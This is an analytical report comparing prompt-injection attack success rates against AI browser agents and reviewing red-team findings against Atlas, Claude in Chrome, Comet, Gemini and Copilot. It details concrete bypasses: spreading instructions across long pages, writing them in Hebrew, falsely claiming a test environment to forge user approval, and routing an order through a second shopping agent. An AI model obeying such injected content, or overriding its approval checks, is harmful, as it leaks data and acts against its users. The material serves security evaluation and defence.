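Anthropic has published attack success rates for browser use since it first tested its Chrome extension with the public. The first appeared in *Piloting Claude in Chrome* in August 2025, and Anthropic reported on improved safeguards that November. VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took later figures from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* covers an old test and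 a new one, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 compares that model with Opus 5 overall.

| Date and model | Attacker | Attempts allowed | Unit counted | Result | Comparable with the row above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, pilot version | 123 prepared cases in 29 scenarios | Not stated | Not stated | 23.6% before new safeguards, 11.2% after | – |
| August 2025, pilot version | Four types of attack specific to browsers | Not stated | Not stated | 35.7% before new safeguards, 0% after | No, different attacks |
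| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | Adaptive program combining known techniques | 100 per environment | Attacks the model encountered | 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with old ones, 1.4% with improved ones | No, new attacker and unit |
| May 2026, Opus 4.8 | Professional red-teamers in 129 environments kept out of training | 10 per environment | Attempts | 31.5% with no safeguards | No, new attacker and unit |
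| Mid-2026, Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios, probably the same ones | Probably 10 per scenario | Either attempts or scenarios | 0%, probably with safeguards | No, safeguards probably differ |
| Mid-2026, Opus 4.5 retested | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | Not stated | Attacks that reached the model | 17.6% with no safeguards, 16.7% with November 2025 ones | No, setup and unit may differ |
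| Mid-2026, Opus 5 | Same as the row above | Not stated | Attacks that reached the model | 3.8% with no safeguards, 0% with the newest ones | Yes |
| September 2026, Opus 5.5 | Several injection tests | Varies | Varies | Similar to or better than Opus 5, without production safeguards | Only with Opus 5 on the same tests |

These rates depend on the test as much as on the product. Opus 4.8 did much worse in May than Opus 4.5 had in November, but it faced human attackers instead of a program and had no safeguards. Its 31.5 per cent is almost certainly a share of attempts rather than of the 129 environments, because no whole number out of 129 gives that percentage. Anthropic's guidance for users of the same model quotes the figure of less than 0.08 per cent discussed earlier. Both figures can be correct, because the lower one includes safeguards and comes from a test of known techniques.

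The early figures are also hard to interpret. The 23.6 per cent matches 29 of the 123 cases, but no whole number of cases gives 11.2 per cent, so Anthropic may have run each case more than once. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, called 11.2 per cent "a catastrophic failure rate". The test in which the rate fell from 35.7 per cent to 0 could have had as few as 14 cases, the smallest number that can give 35.7 per cent. With 14 cases, a result of 0 would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 19 per cent.

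A result of 0 per cent across 129 scenarios is more reassuring, though up to about 2 per cent of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Anthropic later released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, Goel mentions extensive safety testing but gives no injection rates.

### Figures from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity

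The other developers have published fewer results that a buyer could compare. An earlier VentureBeat article compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclosed with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for prompt injection but did not separate browsing from other uses or show how repeated attempts changed the result. Google called Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet" and reported improvements over earlier models, but no absolute rates. The comparison did not include Perplexity.

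Newer figures exist for both OpenAI and Google, but not for their browsers. GPT-Red's results against GPT-5.6 and Google's own tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash can't be used to rank the two companies, because the attackers, tasks and attempts all differ.

The security firm Gray Swan has tested models from several developers on the same attacks. In November 2025, a single strong attack worked on Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6 per cent after ten attempts and 63 per cent after 100. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92 per cent. As in the January 2025 hijacking experiment, the rate rose more slowly than it would have if the attempts were independent, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others.

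Gray Swan's test covered injections in general, not only those in web pages, but it is a useful check on Anthropic's figure of 1.4 per cent for the same model in the same month. Anthropic's figure is the share of individual attacks that succeeded when a program had 100 attempts per environment. If those attempts had been independent, an attacker would have had about a 76 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

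### Better models, better filters or easier tests

Anthropic's November 2025 results are unusually comparable because the company ran the same attacker against four models with three levels of protection. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
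| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Most of the fall in the attack success rate, from 10.7 to 1.4 per cent, came from improved safeguards. With Sonnet 4, the improved safeguards cut the rate from 10.7 to 2.0 per cent, and replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 then lowered it to 1.4 per cent. The safeguards included better classifiers and a better way of steering the model after a classifier flagged a possible attack.

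By mid-2026, the model mattered more. On the new test, the attack success rate without safeguards fell from 17.6 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 3.8 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic then stopped the remaining successful attacks on Opus 5 by adding probes, which screen incoming content, and the classifier that checks each action.

It is harder to work out how much of this came from continuous testing. Anthropic keeps a library of attacks from its automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. It adds new attacks that work, and uses the library to train both its models and its safeguards. But Opus 5 is also more capable than Opus 4.5, and might have resisted more attacks without that training.

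To measure the library's contribution, Anthropic would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the library and one without. That would be very expensive for a model the size of Opus 5, though the retraining experiments on small open models show that researchers can do it more cheaply. Isolating the effect on the filters would be easier, because Anthropic could train one set of probes on last year's library and another on this year's, then test both with the same model.

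Some of the apparent gain may come from changes in measurement. When Anthropic reran its original browser test in 2026, no attacks worked on its newest models, even without probes and classifiers. But the company had also replaced the model that judged whether an attack worked. The new grading system, combined with manual checks, gives fewer false positives, which would lower the measured attack success rates even if the models had stayed the same. Anthropic also tested the newer models with extended reasoning turned on, which was off for the November results.

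Comparisons between models also depend on which attacks are counted. Anthropic counts only attacks that the model encountered, and Opus 4.5 encountered fewer than the newer models did. Suppose an attacker plants 100 injections. If one agent encounters 20 and follows 20 per cent of them, four attacks succeed. If a second agent encounters all 100 and follows 5 per cent, five succeed, even though its published rate would be a quarter of the first agent's. Reporting the number of successful attacks alongside the rate would let readers judge the risk to a user as well as the model's resistance.

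A lower rate also doesn't guarantee a lower risk in use, because the product has changed. During the pilot, Claude asked for approval before high-risk actions unless the user had chosen an experimental autonomous mode. The newest version approves actions that its classifier labels safe. Anthropic ran its August 2025 tests in autonomous mode, so those rates include attacks that a user might have stopped when asked for approval. Users who accept the new default give up part of the protection that pilot users had if they kept the approval requests.

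### The same product against old and new attacks

The best evidence on protection against unfamiliar attacks comes from comparing Anthropic's two tests. The older test uses known techniques, and the newer one uses attacks that professional red-teamers supplied later.

| Model and safeguards | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, none | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 safeguards | 1.4% | 16.7% |
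| Opus 5, none | 0% | 3.8% |
| Opus 5, newest probes and classifier | Not reported | 0% |

In November 2025, the improved safeguards seemed to stop more than four-fifths of the attacks that got past Opus 4.5. Against the newer attacks, the best safeguards from that month stopped only about one in twenty. Changes in grading and settings between the two tests may explain part of this difference, but probably not most of it, because both newer figures for Opus 4.5 come from the same test. The safeguards seem to have worked much better against familiar techniques than against these new ones.

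Opus 5 did much better on both tests, but whether it would do well against attacks that nobody has written yet is less certain. Anthropic doesn't report whether it kept the newer attacks, or others like them, out of the library it used to train Opus 5 and the latest filters. If the library included them, the 0 per cent in the last row could be as misleading as the 1.4 per cent was in November 2025.

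These results come closer than OpenAI's or Google's accounts to tracking a deployed agent over time against both a fixed set of attacks and a new one. But they cover only two points in time, and Anthropic retired the older test once its newest models had reached 0 per cent. It could keep that test as a regression set and have red-teamers write a new set every few months, adding none of the attacks to the library until the test was over. Running each new set on both the previous and current versions would show whether the current version had improved or the new attacks were weaker.

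## What outside researchers found in deployed products

Outside researchers attack AI browsers as users receive them, with the vendor's safeguards in place. They have taken over the agents in all five of the best-known products, including some whose developers test continuously. Their reports are good evidence of which kinds of weakness remain, but most describe only the attacks that worked, so they are poor evidence of how often an attack would succeed.

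### Zenity's attacks on five products

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, presented the widest set of findings at the Black Hat conference on August 5, 2026. It found more than 20 security issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, according to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp*. The researchers planted instructions in emails, calendar invitations and social media posts, and the attack began when a user asked the agent for something routine, such as a summary of the inbox. The examples below come mainly from Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*.

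| Product | What the attacks achieved | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Messaged every WhatsApp contact, placed an Amazon order, gave the attacker access to private source code | Acknowledged the WhatsApp and Amazon findings and later said it had strengthened Atlas |
| Chrome with Gemini | Deleted servers in the user's cloud account, took control of the user's computer | Patched every flaw Zenity reported |
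| Claude in Chrome | Copied Gmail messages, shared the user's Google Drive, took over Slack and X accounts | Classed the findings as "informative" |
| Perplexity Comet | Read local files, took over a 1Password vault, took control of the user's computer | Blocked access to local files, but Zenity bypassed the block twice |
| Edge with Copilot | Leaked browsing history, corrupted a database | Left at least one reported flaw unpatched |

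Companies label a report "informative" when they find it useful but don't think it requires a fix. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that the Claude and Atlas findings were still unpatched when Zenity published them. Of the five companies, only Google patched everything, and it paid Zenity a $1,000 reward. SC Media reports that the others couldn't reproduce some flaws, had seen them before or didn't think they were worth fixing.

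The attack on Claude began with hidden instructions in an email. Claude was supposed to block openly malicious code, so the researchers had it load an innocent-looking code library that they controlled. To take over a Slack account, they requested a login and had Claude pass on the login code that arrived in the user's inbox. Zenity reports that the attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. Companies that rely on staff to approve each action should test that mode too.

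Zenity's findings don't establish which of the five products resisted attacks best, because it hasn't published results from running the same attacks on all of them. Its researchers called Atlas the most hardened browser they had tested. But SC Media's report on the Black Hat talk describes Chrome with Gemini as the only product that performed well, because the researchers couldn't get it to tamper with local files and struggled to make it open a malicious address. That seems to conflict with Zenity's own claim that Gemini gave an attacker control of the user's computer through a programming tool running on it.

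### Four filters and a locked button

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes a WhatsApp attack in which several layers of defence fail one after another. A user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment under the post leads Atlas to the attacker's site, which presents the attack as part of the sign-up. Zenity calls this technique "intent collision" because Atlas merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan.

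A page that spelled out the instructions had fooled Comet, but Atlas first checked the page for malicious content and refused to continue. The researchers then noticed that Atlas got further on a laptop than on a desktop computer with a larger screen. They worked out that it was checking one screenful at a time, so they spread the instructions thinly down a long page.

A second classifier looked for prompt injections, but OpenAI had tuned it mainly for English, and the same instructions in Hebrew got past it. A third check stopped Atlas from opening WhatsApp, but not from acting once it was there. The researchers got past this check by making WhatsApp seem more relevant to the user's request.

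The last safeguard was a standing instruction to ask the user before sending a message. The researchers bypassed it by telling the agent that it was in a test environment and giving approval in the user's name, and Atlas then messaged every contact.

In the Amazon attack, Atlas filled the basket and changed the delivery address, but a limit in its code stopped it from clicking the final purchase button. The researchers spent a couple of days trying to make it click the button and failed. They got the order placed instead by having Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to do it.

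Zenity Labs concludes that filters based on judgement are "labels, not access controls". Its account partly supports OpenAI's more modest aim of making attacks harder. Atlas resisted a page that fooled Comet, and the researchers had to get past several defences to break it. But they didn't have to repeat most of that work. The methods that beat the filters in the WhatsApp attack also worked in the Amazon attack, which was much easier until it reached the purchase button.

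### Which version of Atlas failed

It is unclear whether Zenity successfully attacked Atlas before or after OpenAI retrained the agent in December 2025. OpenAI had published its account of that update by December 23, when Nolan reported on it, and Zenity sent OpenAI its findings on January 11, 2026.

Those dates don't establish which version the researchers attacked, because Zenity gives no version number or test date. In *PleaseFix*, Zenity's co-founder Bargury (2026) describes the browsers in the study as up to date, but some of the work on Atlas could have come before the update. The attacks are evidence about the update only if they worked on the retrained agent. In that case, a developer with privileged access and a great deal of computing power had still missed instructions written in Hebrew and split across a page.

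OpenAI acknowledged the report on February 17. It later told reporters it had strengthened Atlas earlier in 2026 and the same protections now covered browsing in its newer ChatGPT app, but it gave no dates. Zenity maintains that there is no patch, because the weakness is part of how such browsers work. Neither company has published a rerun of the January attacks on a later version, and OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas. A researcher could still try the attacks on the ChatGPT app, but that would test a different product.

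### A scam page tuned on one copy

OpenAI's automated attacker learns quickly because it can read the agent's private reasoning. In March 2026, the security firm Guardio showed that an outsider could get a similar advantage against Perplexity's Comet browser. Comet exchanges messages with Perplexity's servers about the content it views, its planned actions and anything that looks suspicious. Guardio intercepted these messages and used them to improve a scam page, The Hacker News reported.

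Guardio fed the commentary to a generative adversarial network, in which one model normally produces material and another criticises it. Each time Comet hesitated, the system changed the page to remove the cause. Guardio wanted Comet to enter a user's login details on a fake refund page, and Comet did so in under four minutes.

A scam tuned in this way can work on every user of an AI browser, because they generally share the same model and standing instructions. Ordinary phishing has to deceive many different people, some of whom will notice a strange address or an unlikely story. A criminal can test the scam on a private copy of the browser and publish only the version that works.

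Suppose an untuned page succeeds on 1 per cent of visits by agents and a tuned page on 60 per cent. Over 1,000 visits, the untuned page would have about 10 victims and the tuned page about 600. A criminal needs only the most effective attack, but the vendor could publish a success rate of 1 per cent in both cases because that rate is an average over many attacks.

Success would vary between users because the model may respond differently to identical pages, and people have different tabs open and different accounts. The vendor can also block the page, and if it changes the model, the criminal might have to start again. Guardio's result covers only one product, and its claim that a finished page would work "flawlessly on first contact" is a prediction rather than a measured result.

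Guardio's earlier tests suggest that scammers did not always need to tune their pages. In *Scamlexity*, Guardio tested AI browsers on a fake Walmart shop and a real phishing site that imitated Wells Fargo, and found that their safeguards were missing or inconsistent. If scammers now need to tune their pages, that would be some progress, but four minutes is very little extra time.

### Missing isolation

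In January 2026, Trail of Bits looked for weaknesses that many attacks share by tracing how data moves between the agent's conversation, the vendor's servers, the sites the user visits and the rest of the internet. It identified four dangerous data flows: untrusted text entering the conversation, private data entering it, information from the conversation changing the user's accounts or history, and information being sent to an outside address.

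Each additional movement of data makes an attack more serious. With untrusted text alone, the firm got an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. If the agent could also send information out, an attacker could steal the contents of the conversation, and if it could read the user's accounts as well, the attacker could also steal data from them. In one demonstration, an Instagram direct message made the agent leak the user's contacts or snippets of other messages.

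The agent can also be dangerous when nothing leaves the browser. Trail of Bits had an agent silently log the user into an account the attacker controlled. The user might then type private information into it, believing the account was their own.

This analysis suggests that keeping private data out of the conversation would protect users even from attacks nobody has written yet, because no wording can make the agent leak data it doesn't have. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser with none of the user's logins, though users would lose much of the convenience they want from an AI browser. Stopping data from leaving is harder. The firm leaked information through search queries and the lookups browsers use to find a website, even when restrictions blocked more direct routes.

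Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher and vendor agree on when to publish, so outsiders can't check whether those vendors fixed the flaws. By March, the firm had publicly demonstrated four injection techniques against Comet that extracted private data from services such as Gmail.

### A puzzle that fooled six products

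In June 2026, LayerX, another browser-security company, published a test of Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and three smaller browsers, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. Its researchers built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded deliberately wrong answers, such as two plus two equals five. Once the agents had learned that "incorrect" actions were acceptable in the game, the last step was to hand over the user's credentials, and all six failed to recognise this as theft.

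The agents fetched the supposed credentials from a private code repository where the user was logged in. LayerX used a harmless text file in place of real secrets, according to The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*. The test is good evidence that the agents would carry private data from one site to another, but slightly weaker evidence that they would do the same with a real password, since an agent might be less careful with an obviously harmless file.

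LayerX reported its findings to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI fixed the flaw in Atlas. Anthropic tried to fix its extension, but LayerX reports that the fix failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the other three companies never replied.

eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* dates the disclosure to OpenAI to October 30, 2025, nine days after Atlas launched. LayerX had therefore found this attack before OpenAI announced its December update. The fix may have been part of that update, but OpenAI could also have added a filter or another safeguard.

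### Flaws that bypass the model

Some attacks bypass the model. Varonis' *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers* examines the channels through which Comet, Atlas and Edge receive commands. Each browser trusts certain web addresses owned by its vendor. An attacker who managed to run code on one of those sites could command the browser directly.

Varonis showed part of this attack in Edge. When its researchers asked Copilot to open an address, the assistant replied that it couldn't. They then opened the address by sending a command from the code of Copilot's own page. A real attacker would first need a separate flaw in that page.

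In April 2026, Varonis described a version of Copilot in which Microsoft had not yet enabled autonomous features, although its code already contained tools for them. By August, Zenity had reported using Edge's agent to corrupt a database. Microsoft may have enabled the features between the two reports, or the two firms may have tested different modes. Either way, a buyer can't assume that an old test of "Edge with Copilot" covers the current product.

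The security firm Koi found that any website could send a prompt to Claude's browser extension by exploiting a vulnerable third-party component that the extension trusted. Koi reported the problem on December 26, 2025, and Anthropic released a fix 20 days later. The extension now accepts such prompts only from the exact address of Claude's site, and Koi confirmed that its attack no longer worked.

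That check didn't protect against code running inside Claude's site. LayerX showed that another extension, even one with no special permissions, could inject code there and use it to command Claude. In May 2026, the security firm Manifold reported that a forged click could trigger one of the nine built-in prompts in Claude's extension. Anthropic closed that report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, which "remains open pending a complete fix", according to The Hacker News (2026).

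Manifold's attack worked whether the user had chosen Opus, Sonnet or Fable, because the flaw was in the extension. A forged click starts a prompt that the extension itself supplies, so the probes Anthropic uses to screen web content may find nothing suspicious. The separate check on each action might still prevent some of the harm.

### Which failures a fuzzer could have found

A fuzzer can find only the kinds of failure that its inputs, test environment and success detector allow. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has run a public fuzzer on all these products.

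| Kind of failure | Example | Could a repeated fuzzer have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | Guardio's scam page | Yes, and an automated search did |
| New technique | LayerX's puzzle | Possibly, if it tries fictional settings over several steps |
| Another language | Hebrew instructions in Atlas | Yes, if it writes in many languages |
| Page layout | Instructions spread over several screens | Yes, if it tests long pages and different window sizes |
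| Several services combined | A comment on X that leads to WhatsApp | Only with logged-in test accounts on the right services |
| A second agent | Rufus placing the order | Only if the test includes that agent and checks the final order |
| Delayed effect | False entries in the browsing history | Only if the test continues after the malicious page closes |
| Faulty block | Zenity's return to local files in Comet | Yes, with an ordinary fuzzer for web addresses |
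| Design flaw | A forged click in Claude's extension | Not by changing text on a page |

The Hebrew attack was probably the easiest to anticipate. AutoPI's catalogue already includes disguising instructions by writing them in another language, and a team could translate its regression set in an afternoon. Page layout is easier to overlook. A fuzzer that always uses the same window size could run for months without revealing the layout effect that Zenity's researchers noticed when they changed computers.

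For attacks that combine services, the test environment matters more than the attack text. MUZZLE found cross-site attacks because its simulated sites included several applications with logged-in users. A simulated shop without an assistant like Rufus could not have exposed the Amazon attack. The detector matters too, because one that checked only for a click on the purchase button would have recorded a successful defence even though the order went through.

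The test also has to run long enough to catch delayed effects. Zenity's researchers used a malicious site to add false entries to the browser's history, and the agent later treated these entries as facts about the user. They remain until the user clears the history. Cohen's fuzzer would miss this attack, as it misses other delayed effects.

To find design flaws, a specialist has to examine which sites and extensions can send commands to the agent, and whether the browser checks where each command came from. Conventional fuzzing can help by varying those commands, but running thousands more prompt injections against the model would not help.

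### Retraining and removing access

The clearest repairs came from restricting access. Koi could confirm the fix to Claude's extension because the new version rejected every command from the wrong address. Varonis found a similar limit in Comet, which switches off the agent's tools when a prompt arrives through a link. The researchers couldn't trigger the tools that way.

Such limits can still fail. Zenity reported on October 22, 2025 that Comet could access local files, and Perplexity released a fix on January 23, 2026, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix*. Zenity got past the fix by writing a file's address in another form, and further patches followed in February. Zenity also bypassed blocks in Chrome and Edge that were meant to stop their agents from reaching programs on the user's own computer.

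Fixing a faulty limit is usually easier than fixing a model's judgement. A developer can list the forms a file address may take, or allow only known safe addresses. The Rufus attack is harder to prevent because OpenAI doesn't control Amazon's assistant. Atlas could have treated any message to a shopping assistant as a possible purchase and asked for approval, but that would have interrupted many harmless requests.

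Zenity reported that, before publication, Perplexity had fixed the underlying problem in Comet that allowed the 1Password attack, and that 1Password attributed the root cause to the browser. 1Password still added new security options in late January. A company that uses both products can benefit from access limits in either one.

No outside researcher has publicly confirmed that retraining stopped any of these attacks. OpenAI fixed the problem that LayerX's puzzle exposed in Atlas but hasn't explained how, and Google hasn't described how it patched the flaws in Chrome. Vendors may have made some attacks rarer through retraining without marking any report as fixed. A single demonstration can show that a vendor has removed a permission, but not that a model's attack success rate has fallen. The public record may therefore understate how useful retraining is.

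### The missing failures

Zenity's account of the two days it spent on the purchase button is a rare example of researchers describing what didn't work. But they don't report how many pages they tried against each of Atlas's other defences. A video of a successful attack can look the same whether the attack works in one run out of two or one out of 200. The first attack is an immediate danger to anyone who opens the page, while the second needs many visits to work.

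Low success rates could also explain some of the disagreements with vendors. If an attack works in 5 per cent of runs and the vendor tries it ten times, there is a 60 per cent chance that all ten attempts will fail. The vendor could then truthfully report that it couldn't reproduce a real flaw that the researchers had found.

Zenity and LayerX, like Seraphic, have a commercial interest in alarming results, which can affect which tests they run and which results they publicise. News reports can also introduce errors. SC Media reported that Zenity's researchers got Rufus to swap a cheap item for an Xbox. In Zenity's account, the order was for a tablet, and Rufus wrongly described it as an Xbox.

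Unlike these demonstrations, public competitions record how many attacks were attempted and how many succeeded. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, each of the 13 models would have faced about 21,000 attempts if the attempts were spread evenly. The most resistant model had a success rate of 0.5 per cent, which would still mean about 100 successful attacks.

Zenity found that the simple page that fooled Comet failed against Atlas, which fits the competition's finding that attacks transfer more easily from resistant models to weaker ones than the reverse. But the competition tested models in set scenarios, so its results don't measure how often the same attacks would get past a finished browser's filters, approval requests and limits on access.
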